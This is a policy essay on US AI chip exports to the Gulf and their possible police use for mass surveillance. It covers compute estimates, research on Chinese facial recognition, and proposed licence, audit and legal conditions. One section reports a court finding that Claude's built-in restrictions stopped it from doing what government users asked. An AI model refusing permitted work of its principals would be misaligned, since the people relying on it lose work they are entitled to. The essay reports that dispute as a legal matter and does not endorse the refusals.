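Suppose a police ministry wants an AI model to read every text message in a country of ten million people, slightly fewer than live in the UAE, and mark the ones that criticise the government. Unit 8200 already had a system, called "noisy message", that gave Palestinians' text messages a danger rating. Language models read text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The calculation assumes that:

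- each person sends 100 messages a day
- an average message is 30 tokens long
- one chip reads 5,000 tokens a second

The country then produces 10,000,000 × 100 × 30 = 30 billion tokens a day, so the ministry must process about 350,000 tokens a second. At 5,000 tokens a second per chip, it needs about 70 chips, or 0.2% of the 35,000 that the United States authorised for G42 in November 2025. Nvidia sells these chips in racks of 72, so one rack would be enough.

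People could not read a billion messages a day. An officer who spent five seconds on each would read 5,760 in an eight-hour shift, so the job would take about 174,000 officers. Older filtering equipment could search all the messages for forbidden words, but it could not recognise a complaint that avoided them.

The speed of the chip is the least certain assumption. A small model can read much faster than 5,000 tokens a second, while a large one that reasons about each message would be much slower. If the chips ran at a tenth of the assumed speed and the ministry wanted to keep up with an evening peak three times the average, it would need 2,100 chips, or 6% of the order. The estimate leaves out photographs and the work of turning phone calls into text. It also assumes that the ministry can get the messages in readable form, which end-to-end encryption would prevent.

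A chip cap low enough to prevent surveillance would leave the country hardly able to build a commercial AI data centre. Unit 8200's main problem was storage, which a chip cap would not have affected. Caps make more sense against diversion, because training an advanced model takes thousands of chips.

A chip shortage slowed the Chinese censorship company Geedge Networks because it could not legally buy better chips at all. Refusing to sell a surveillance company any advanced chips can slow it down, but a country allowed to buy tens of thousands would have more than enough for a police project. The project could be a fraction of one per cent of a data centre's total workload, which would make it hard to spot from that total. To find it, an operator would have to know which customer was running it.

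### What facial recognition did for Chinese police

Such systems do not necessarily help a government keep control. The best evidence that they can is in *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023), which studied police purchases of facial recognition in China. The study took 9,267 protests, demands and threats from news reports between 2014 and 2020 and matched them to places. It also searched almost three million government contracts from 2013 to 2019 for purchases from 7,837 Chinese facial-recognition firms, and found 28,023 by police and other security bodies.

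They first asked whether the police buy more surveillance technology after unrest. They compared each prefecture (the level of government below the province) with itself over time, allowing for changes that affected the whole country. When unrest rose by one standard deviation, a measure of how much it typically varies, security purchases of facial recognition rose by 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter, and purchases of surveillance cameras rose by about 0.4.

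It is harder to tell whether facial recognition works. Police buy it where they expect unrest, so a simple comparison could make it seem to cause protests. Beraja and colleagues avoided this problem by using the weather, which affects whether people gather but which the police cannot control. They estimated which weather conditions tend to accompany unrest, then tested whether those conditions led to less unrest in places that had already bought more facial recognition.

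A one-standard-deviation increase in police purchases of facial recognition cut the effect of protest-friendly weather on protests by about a quarter. Where police had bought both facial recognition and cameras, a similar increase cut it by at least half. Cameras alone made no clear difference. Neither did AI bought by public bodies such as hospitals and schools, which suggests that the result doesn't just reflect richer or better-run local governments. Police departments also hired fewer officers in the year after buying the technology, and a larger share of the new recruits worked at desks.

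The evidence that facial recognition alone reduces unrest is weaker than the evidence that unrest leads governments to buy it. In Beraja and colleagues' simplest test, the reduction is significant only at the 10% level, though the result is stronger when they allow for differences in population. Unrest may also have fallen because the police detained the organisers, or because people were afraid of being recognised. The main analysis leaves out contracts signed by provincial governments, which account for almost 40% of the security contracts in Xinjiang. Beraja and colleagues do not claim that AI is the main reason for China's political stability.

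The purchases also helped the industry. Within two years of a first security contract in a place with recent unrest, a firm had produced about 49% more software, including commercial products, and was three times as likely to have begun exporting.

### Which governments buy it abroad

*Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2025) covers 1,636 deals from 2008 to 2021 in which firms in 36 countries sold facial recognition and related AI to buyers in 136. The data come mostly from company announcements and news reports. China had the most deals, with 250, followed by the United States with 215. The table gives the average number of deals per importing country.

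| Seller | Strong democracies | Weak democracies and autocracies |
|---|---|---|
| All countries | 18.2 | 8.5 |
| China | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| United States | 2.4 | 0.8 |

China therefore accounts for about a quarter of the deals in the second group but only 9% in the first. To check whether this simply reflected general patterns of trade with China, Beraja and colleagues compared the deals with trade in other advanced technologies, such as robots. Chinese surveillance AI still went disproportionately to weak democracies and autocracies, while American surveillance AI did not. Autocracies and weak democracies, unlike mature democracies, were also more likely to buy from China in years of unrest. Their political institutions tended to deteriorate at the same time, but this doesn't establish that the purchases caused the decline.

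The data measure the number of deals, not their value, so a small camera contract counts as much as a national system. They also include some fairly harmless projects, such as security equipment from the German company Bosch for a bridge between Hong Kong and mainland China. American firms may not disclose embarrassing customers, though the results on China hardly change when the United States is excluded. A Chinese system that runs on American chips would presumably count as Chinese, so the figures show little about who supplies the underlying hardware.

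*Exporting the surveillance state via trade in AI* (2023) concluded that governments should regulate AI trade like trade in products that harm people other than the buyer and seller. The comparison fits because the people whose faces are in a surveillance database are not parties to the sale.

### Would refusal hand the market to Huawei?

The main argument for selling to the Gulf is that a refusal would not protect anyone. The Washington Institute's *Semiconductors, AI, and the Gulf* warned in November 2024 that excessive caution could drive countries towards the markets of America's adversaries. The Trump administration used a similar argument when it withdrew the AI Diffusion Rule in May 2025. As a case about surveillance, and not only about trade, the argument needs four premises:

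1. Chinese companies could supply what American companies refused to.
2. Gulf governments would buy it.
3. The people under surveillance would be no better off, and perhaps worse off, with Chinese equipment.
4. By selling, the United States gains influence that it uses to limit repression.

The trade data show that China has plenty of cameras and facial recognition to sell, but it is much less certain that it can supply AI chips in the numbers the Gulf wants. *UAE deepens AI links with US after past curbs over China* (Reuters, 2025) cited sources saying that the UAE might be allowed to import 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year. Chinese companies were still ordering Nvidia chips in 2026, and a country that is short of chips at home is unlikely to have hundreds of thousands to spare, although Beijing could send some to the Gulf for political reasons and its output may grow. But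 a police ministry needs far fewer. Huawei could probably supply the seventy or even the two thousand chips in the message-reading example, but not enough to fill a one-gigawatt campus.

Refusing to sell the UAE American chips would therefore damage its AI industry more than its ability to watch people. This supports the sellers' claim that refusal alone would not prevent surveillance. Washington also has a lot to bargain with, because the Gulf states cannot easily get what they most want elsewhere.

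Chinese suppliers are a real option for Gulf governments, since Huawei and Alibaba Cloud already operate in the UAE. But Reuters reported that G42 began giving up its Chinese hardware and investments when the United States pressed it to.

The third premise is plausible. Microsoft eventually cut off part of a military customer's service, and it is hard to imagine Huawei doing the same to a police ministry over human rights. But the customer, Unit 8200, reportedly planned to move its recordings to Amazon, not to a Chinese company. One company's refusal achieves little if an American competitor takes the customer, whereas an export licence condition would bind Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle.

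The last premise, that influence limits repression, is the weakest. Washington has used its influence to keep technology from China and attract Emirati investment, rather than to limit repression. It has asked for less over time. Just Security saw no new security commitments from the UAE in return for the July 2026 rule, and no visible concessions on the UAE's relations with China or Russia. It expects the rule to increase Emirati influence over American AI policy.

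In November 2026 the UAE and Qatar joined another American initiative, the San Francisco Declaration, which is meant to protect AI supply chains and critical infrastructure. According to Al-Monitor's *Middle East allies sign US AI pact* (2026), the declaration proposes working groups on policy frameworks, AI adoption, supply chains, security hubs and resilience. This list does not include signatories' surveillance of their own citizens.

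Defenders of the sales can fairly reply that diplomats raise human rights in private, and that a supplier who has left has no influence. Microsoft could act against Unit 8200 only because the unit was its customer. G42's break with Chinese suppliers is good evidence that the UAE will change its conduct to get American chips. Nobody knows whether the UAE would accept limits on how its police and intelligence agencies use computing power, because the public terms include none.

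## Conditions that could limit surveillance use of exported AI infrastructure

Inspections that only count chips cannot detect misuse by the buyer. To limit misuse, the exporting government has to decide who may use the machines and what they may run, and arrange for someone to check. It could do this through export licences, supply contracts or company law, or leave misuse for the courts to deal with afterwards.

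### Licences that name users and forbid uses

BIS can attach conditions to any licence it grants. If a condition forbids a use, a police ministry that uses the equipment that way breaks the export rules, just as a reseller does when it diverts goods. An American company that knowingly keeps servicing the machines would also break the rules. Much of the equipment in Chinese police departments arrived without such conditions.

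The wording matters a lot. A ban on "repression" would achieve little, because no buyer would admit to it. It is better to describe what the system does. For example, a licence could forbid the buyer, and anyone the buyer lets onto the machines, to:

- match faces filmed in public places against a population register
- search the messages or calls of people whom no court order names
- sort or score people by ethnicity or religion

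An auditor could check these conditions without first deciding whether the government is repressive. Together they cover much of what the Xinjiang police, the Libyan users of Eagle and Israel's Unit 8200 did. But police have good reasons to want exceptions, such as finding a kidnapped child, and will try to use them for ordinary work. The condition about court orders is also weak where judges do what the security service tells them, since a judge could sign an order with 100,000 names on it.

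The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) already approves particular companies by name in its July 2026 list for the UAE, but it approves the government as a whole. A useful licence would name the health ministry, leave out the interior ministry, and forbid the two to share machines, since government departments in apartheid South Africa processed work for one another. BIS would depend on its officer in the country to check compliance. Because Emirati agencies no longer need licences for new AI chips, BIS would have to put these conditions into the approved-user list itself. The change would be simpler for Humain in Saudi Arabia, which still needs licences.

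### Trusted countries, sworn declarations and biometrics

In August 2026, lawmakers wrote to Commerce Secretary Lutnick asking that BIS finish and strengthen its 2024 rules. Their letter, which Senator Ron Wyden's office published, includes three proposals relevant to the Gulf.

The lawmakers' main proposal is a "trusted countries list". The 2024 draft from the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricted what Americans could supply to police and intelligence agencies in named countries, but it did not cover Saudi or Emirati police. The lawmakers would instead require Americans to get a licence to do business with intelligence and security agencies everywhere except in countries that respect human rights and do not spy on the United States. Exporters would have to work out whether a customer is a security agency, and BIS would judge the applications.

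The UAE should fail both tests, given its treatment of Ahmed Mansoor and the American targets of Project Raven. But in July BIS put the UAE in Country Group A:5, the nearest existing example of a trusted-country list, because of its alliance with the United States and its investments. A future Commerce Secretary could choose countries for a new list in the same way. Congress could make that harder by writing the criteria into law and requiring BIS to publish its findings on each country. The spying test is also stricter than it looks, because friendly governments collect intelligence on the United States too.

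The lawmakers' second idea concerns private surveillance companies, which often hide their client lists. A foreign surveillance company could buy American goods freely only if it gave its suppliers a sworn statement that none of its clients were police or intelligence agencies outside the trusted countries. An American supplier that knew as little about its final customers as Utimaco did would have to ask about them. Surveillance companies have faced similar requirements before, since bidders for Syria's monitoring system had to make a sworn declaration about Israel.

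A dishonest buyer can lie, as Computerlinks did when it falsely named customers in Iraq and Afghanistan. A false oath would still give prosecutors a simple charge, though only against people they can reach. If an oath is enough to satisfy BIS, a supplier has less reason to look further, so the rule should say that known warning signs override the oath. The buyer would also have to renew the oath, since it may sign a police contract the following month.

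Finally, the lawmakers want the proposed control on facial recognition to cover other biometric systems, such as those that recognise people by their walk or heartbeat, and software that sorts people by race, sex or ethnicity. This would help with finished products, such as Dell's police laptop with "all-race recognition", but would do little about a data centre, where a ministry can train its own model or download a published one. The lawmakers proposed no conditions on the chips themselves.

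### Licences for services and rented computing

A ministry that rents computing power never receives a chip, so it normally needs no export licence. Cloud companies have built their compliance around BIS's old view that their services are not exports. *China's Technogenocide*, a report by Cota, Elkins and other students at Yale's Jackson School, quotes Amazon's guidance, which leaves responsibility for export compliance with the customer.

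Two versions of the Remote Access Security Act would let BIS require licences for rented access, but they differ in a way that determines whether the bill could affect the Gulf. The House text, printed in the Congressional Record's *Remote Access Security Act* (2026), defines remote access as access by "a foreign person" over a network from a different location than the item. This seems to cover a ministry that logs in to a data centre across town. Before BIS could require a licence, the Commerce Secretary would have to find that the use could seriously threaten national security or foreign policy.

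The Senate text covers only users from China (with Hong Kong and Macau), Russia, Iran and North Korea, according to *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act* (Senator McCormick's office, 2025). Its examples of dangerous uses include surveillance that undermines human rights through spyware, location tracking or biometric identification. So BIS could require a licence when a Chinese police contractor rents chips in Abu Dhabi for face recognition, but not when the Emirati police rent them for the same purpose. Representative Baumgartner, who supported the House bill, described it on the floor as if it had the same limit, so some members may not have noticed that it was broader.

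The type of service the law covers also matters. IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a brief from a Washington think tank, distinguishes between renting bare machines, renting a managed platform for building models, and using finished software online. The Senate text covers only bare machines. IAPS wants to add managed platforms, because companies can train models on them too. A police force, however, may well buy finished software, such as a service that identifies people from photographs. IAPS thinks the House text already covers finished software, but warns that too broad a law would give the executive sweeping power over ordinary online services. Congress could narrow that power by naming the forbidden uses.

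Washington recently restricted access to software in this way. According to IAPS, the Commerce Secretary told the AI company Anthropic by letter that it needed a licence to export or transfer two of its models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, to foreign nationals anywhere. Anthropic shut down access. It was unclear whether existing law let the government restrict online use, but the episode shows that officials can act quickly against a single supplier.

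Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026), a law firm's analysis from 30 July, gave the bill a meaningful chance of passing, perhaps as part of the annual defence bill. The bill was then awaiting a Senate vote. Even the House version would leave a gap, because the police never have remote access if a state company runs the surveillance itself and sends them only a list of names.

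### An outside operator, usage records and an audit

Unit 8200's project left traces in Microsoft's own business records long before the company's lawyers looked for them. A condition could therefore require an outside operator to keep such records and have an independent auditor read them every three months. For each account, the operator would record:

- the customer's legal name and owners, and anyone it resells to
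- the number of chips and hours it uses, and the amount it stores
- the networks its data come from and go to

The networks are the least obvious item and probably the most useful. In the message-reading example, a day's messages at roughly four bytes a token take up 120 gigabytes, or about 44 terabytes a year. The Israeli military had about 260 times that yearly amount on Microsoft's servers, mostly because sound takes up far more space than text. An alarm based on storage might have found Unit 8200's recordings, but it would miss a system that reads every text message in the country. It would be much harder to find an innocent explanation for a steady feed from the phone companies into a ministry's account.

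BIS could choose the auditor and have the host pay through a fee on each chip. An auditor chosen by the operator would have a reason not to find problems. The audit could still fail because the host will ask to exempt its army and intelligence services, which are the users most likely to run such a project. A reasonable compromise would keep the contents of their accounts secret but disclose the accounts' existence, size and data sources. The audit could also fail because operators' local employees may be loyal to the customer, as some of Microsoft's reportedly were.

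### Suppliers' terms and the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Suppliers can also forbid surveillance in their own terms of use, as Microsoft did. Governments may dispute such terms, as the Pentagon did with Anthropic's.

Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security work but still banned using its Claude models for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a blog post based on the court's opinion, gives the dates. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, ordered that AI contracts allow "any lawful use". On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to agree, and it refused. On 3 March he declared Claude a supply chain risk, and three days later the Pentagon ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

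Hegseth excluded Anthropic under a 2018 procurement law that lets agencies bar suppliers who might sabotage or manipulate their systems. Two of three D.C. Circuit judges upheld the exclusion on 25 September in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked, and that a dispute over whether the contract barred its use in an overseas operation had left the department unsure it would work when needed. He rejected Anthropic's free speech claim because the department had excluded the company for refusing an essential contract term, not for its views on regulating AI.

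The Pentagon has a serious argument that an army can't plan around a tool that might refuse in the middle of an operation. In its 13 October petition for a rehearing by the full court, Anthropic replies that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of hostility. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reports that the company also relies on a conflicting decision by a federal court in California about a parallel designation. The petition was still open on 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably take the case. He notes that the full court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

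The case concerns a government choosing what to buy for itself, so it does not stop an American supplier from refusing a foreign ministry. But it is fairly strong evidence that a supplier's terms last only as long as the customer, or a government with power over the supplier, tolerates them. Anthropic could do without the customer it lost, but an operator inside the Gulf might lose access to the whole country.

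An export licence that forbids reading everyone's messages would help an American operator refuse a ministry that asks for this. The operator could say it has no choice, and its American rivals would be bound by the same terms. The weakness is that the US government would have to insist on this limit abroad after punishing a supplier for keeping a narrower version of it at home.

### Delivery in stages

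The exporting government keeps more influence if it approves chip exports in batches, each only after a clean audit of the last. G42's approval expires in April 2027, but renewal depends on G42 becoming an American company, not on how anyone uses the chips.

A licence could make the release of the next 10,000 chips conditional on the auditor certifying the previous two reports, and could stop deliveries automatically if the host refuses the auditor entry. The automatic stop matters because BIS has suspended or delayed controls when a trade negotiation made them inconvenient. With this clause, BIS would have to decide openly to resume deliveries, rather than letting them continue by not acting.

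Delivering chips in batches cannot prevent a small surveillance project, such as one that needs 70 chips, because the first delivery would easily cover it. The threat to withhold later batches also weakens as the site fills up, although it partly recovers whenever the host wants the next generation of chips. Stopping a project that is already running requires someone who can close the account, so staged delivery works much better with an outside operator.

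### Company due diligence under EU law

The European Union's due diligence directive requires very large companies to identify and address human rights damage in their own operations, their subsidiaries and their "chains of activities", according to the European Commission. Parliament and governments cut the directive back sharply before it applied to any company. It now covers EU companies with at least 5,000 employees and €1.5 billion in turnover, and foreign companies with at least that turnover in the EU. They must comply from July 2029, and the maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover.

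The directive's threshold for foreign companies would include the largest American cloud companies. But the directive leaves out firms like Area and RCS, so it would not have applied to the specialist companies that sold monitoring systems to Syria. The duty is also weaker when products pass through a chain of resellers, as NetApp's storage did on its way to Syria. Where several risks are equally serious, companies may look first at those involving their direct business partners, according to a European Parliament summary.

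The 2024 directive has a bigger gap for equipment sellers. After a sale, a company's chain of activities covers only the distribution, transport and storage of its products, not what the customer does with them. The directive also excludes export-controlled goods once a government has authorised the export. A company that sells chips to a Gulf ministry may therefore have no duty to ask about police use of them. A cloud company is more likely to have this duty, because running the ministry's account is arguably part of its own operations, but no regulator has yet tested this.

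The amendments made the directive less useful to victims by removing a common European rule on compensation, a change that many business groups had sought, according to JD Supra's *EU Sustainability Omnibus Published in the Official Journal*. People who want to sue must now rely on the laws of individual member states. *CSDDD amending directive published in the Official Journal of the European Union*, from the German law firm Noerr, notes that the EU also limited requests for information from partners with fewer than 5,000 employees. Companies may ask them only for what they cannot reasonably get elsewhere. This spares small suppliers paperwork, but it also makes it easier for a small surveillance contractor to withhold information.

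France has had its own due diligence law since 2017, and national authorities will enforce the EU's version. Both laws are most effective with suppliers that already fear for their reputations.

### A new right to sue

Cope (2026) writes for EFF in *U.S. Supreme Court Deals Final Blow to Corporate Human Rights Accountability* that only a new law from Congress could revive suits against suppliers under the Alien Tort Statute. Scheffer (2026), a former American ambassador for war crimes issues who backed the plaintiffs, writes in *The Supreme Court's Cisco Ruling Clears the Way for U.S. Tech* that he would not be surprised if some companies now tried to profit from abuses abroad.

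The law would have to mention accomplices explicitly, or the U.S. Supreme Court would interpret it as excluding them. A workable text might read: "A company that knowingly gives substantial help to torture, forced disappearance or extrajudicial killing is liable to the victim, wherever the abuse took place, if it gave any of that help from the United States." This wording covers companies, accomplices and abuses abroad, and "knowingly" avoids the purpose test that defeated the claim against IBM. The 2016 terrorism law is a precedent for most of it.

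Judges would check compliance years after the event, and the evidence would still be in police archives. Mandatory usage records would improve the victims' chances, since a court could order an American operator to produce them. Suppliers would deserve some protection in return, such as a defence for companies that obtained a licence, kept to its conditions and reported what they saw. That would largely meet the complaint that juries might punish sales the government had approved. The law would still not help people whom the police put under surveillance but take no further action against.

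### An invented agreement for 35,000 chips

Suppose a Gulf state of ten million people signs an agreement that includes all these conditions. A state company owns the site and its 35,000 chips. An American cloud company operates 25,000 of them. The American company reserves 1,000 for the interior ministry, which says it needs them for passports, and rents 24,000 to foreign tenants. The state company's staff run the remaining 10,000.

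The police want to read every text message in the country and flag critics, which takes about 70 chips. They could use the ministry's account, hire the state company, or buy the service from a foreign surveillance firm that rents chips. The table gives the earliest point at which each condition could expose or block the project.

| Condition | Ministry's account | State company | Foreign tenant |
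|---|---|---|---|
| Named users and forbidden uses | At licensing, if BIS refuses to name the interior ministry | Not at licensing, but the project breaks the licence | Not at licensing, unless tenants need approval |
| Sworn declaration about clients | Does not apply | Only if BIS treats it as a surveillance company | At sign-up, if the rule covers renting |
| Remote access licence (House text) | Before the account opens | Before the police log in, but not if they only receive names | Before the account opens |
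| Outside operator and audit | First audit | Never, because the company's staff run the chips | First audit |
| Delivery in stages | Next batch, after a bad audit | Next batch, if somebody reports the project | Next batch, after a bad audit |
| EU due diligence | At signing, if it applies to the operator | Unlikely | At sign-up, if it applies to the operator |
| Right to sue | Years later, after torture or killing | Years later, against an American supplier that knew | Years later, against an American operator that knew |

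If BIS approved a ministry's use of the infrastructure for passports only, an auditor might later find that the ministry's account was receiving a constant feed from the country's two phone companies. The ministry might explain that it was blocking fraudulent text messages, which would be plausible because a fraud filter also has to read every message. The auditor could check this explanation without opening any messages, by using the operator's network records to see where the results go. A fraud filter sends instructions back to the phone companies, while a surveillance system sends names to the police.

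BIS could then hold back the next batch and order the operator to close the ministry's account without interrupting the foreign tenants. With only the safeguards public today, the same 70 chips would probably run unnoticed.

A police force trying to avoid detection would take its surveillance project to the state company. The outside audit would detect the project only if it covered all 35,000 chips, including the 10,000 that the company runs itself. If the host rejects an audit of all the chips, the exporter should reduce the share that the state company may run, or at least bar the company from police work.

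### Objections

Host governments will object that no sovereign state lets foreigners decide how its police work. The UAE has accepted comparable limits before. In its 2009 nuclear agreement with the United States, it gave up enriching uranium and reprocessing spent fuel, and international inspectors visit its reactors. But a nuclear agreement protects other countries, while an agreement limiting police use of AI chips would protect Emiratis and foreign residents from the UAE government, which would probably resent it more. The government could still refuse the chips, or build its police system on Chinese ones, which it could get in the small numbers required.

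Tenants have a better reason to object, because a hospital or newspaper that rents computing power doesn't want an auditor, two governments and a cloud company studying its records. Even records without contents reveal a lot, such as which foreign servers a newsroom contacts, and the host government might use the audit to find its critics. To reduce that danger, the auditor could examine only government bodies, state companies, their contractors and anyone with a feed from a phone network or public cameras, and send details only to BIS. Some intrusion would remain, and tenants should know about it before they sign.

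Audit costs are easier to bear for AI data centers than they were for routers. If each chip and its share of the building cost $50,000, the hypothetical site would cost $1.75 billion. A team of 20 auditors and engineers at $300,000 each would cost $6 million a year, or about 0.3% of that. With 25 officers abroad, BIS could monitor a few dozen very large buildings, though it could never follow millions of ordinary shipments. Delay would probably cost the companies more than the audit, since expensive chips lose value while the companies wait for a certificate.

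The exporting government's incentives are the hardest problem. It wants the investment, the alliance and the sales, and the people under surveillance cannot vote in its elections. Even the critics in Congress focus on China. In the House debate on remote access, Representative Gabe Amo attacked the chip sales to Saudi Arabia and the UAE as a danger to American technology but did not mention Saudi or Emirati police. The House bill would require the Commerce Department to brief Congress on the security risk and economic effect of any new remote access rule, but not its effect on human rights.

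Congress could add that subject to the briefings and require the State Department's agreement before BIS relaxes conditions for a country. In their August letter, published by the Office of Rep. Kamlager-Dove, two House Democrats had to ask whether the State, Defense and Energy Departments had signed off on the UAE's upgrade. A published audit summary would help people outside government notice when officials ignore a bad result. But a president who wants a deal badly enough can usually find a way to approve it, and a Congress that mainly worries about China may not object.
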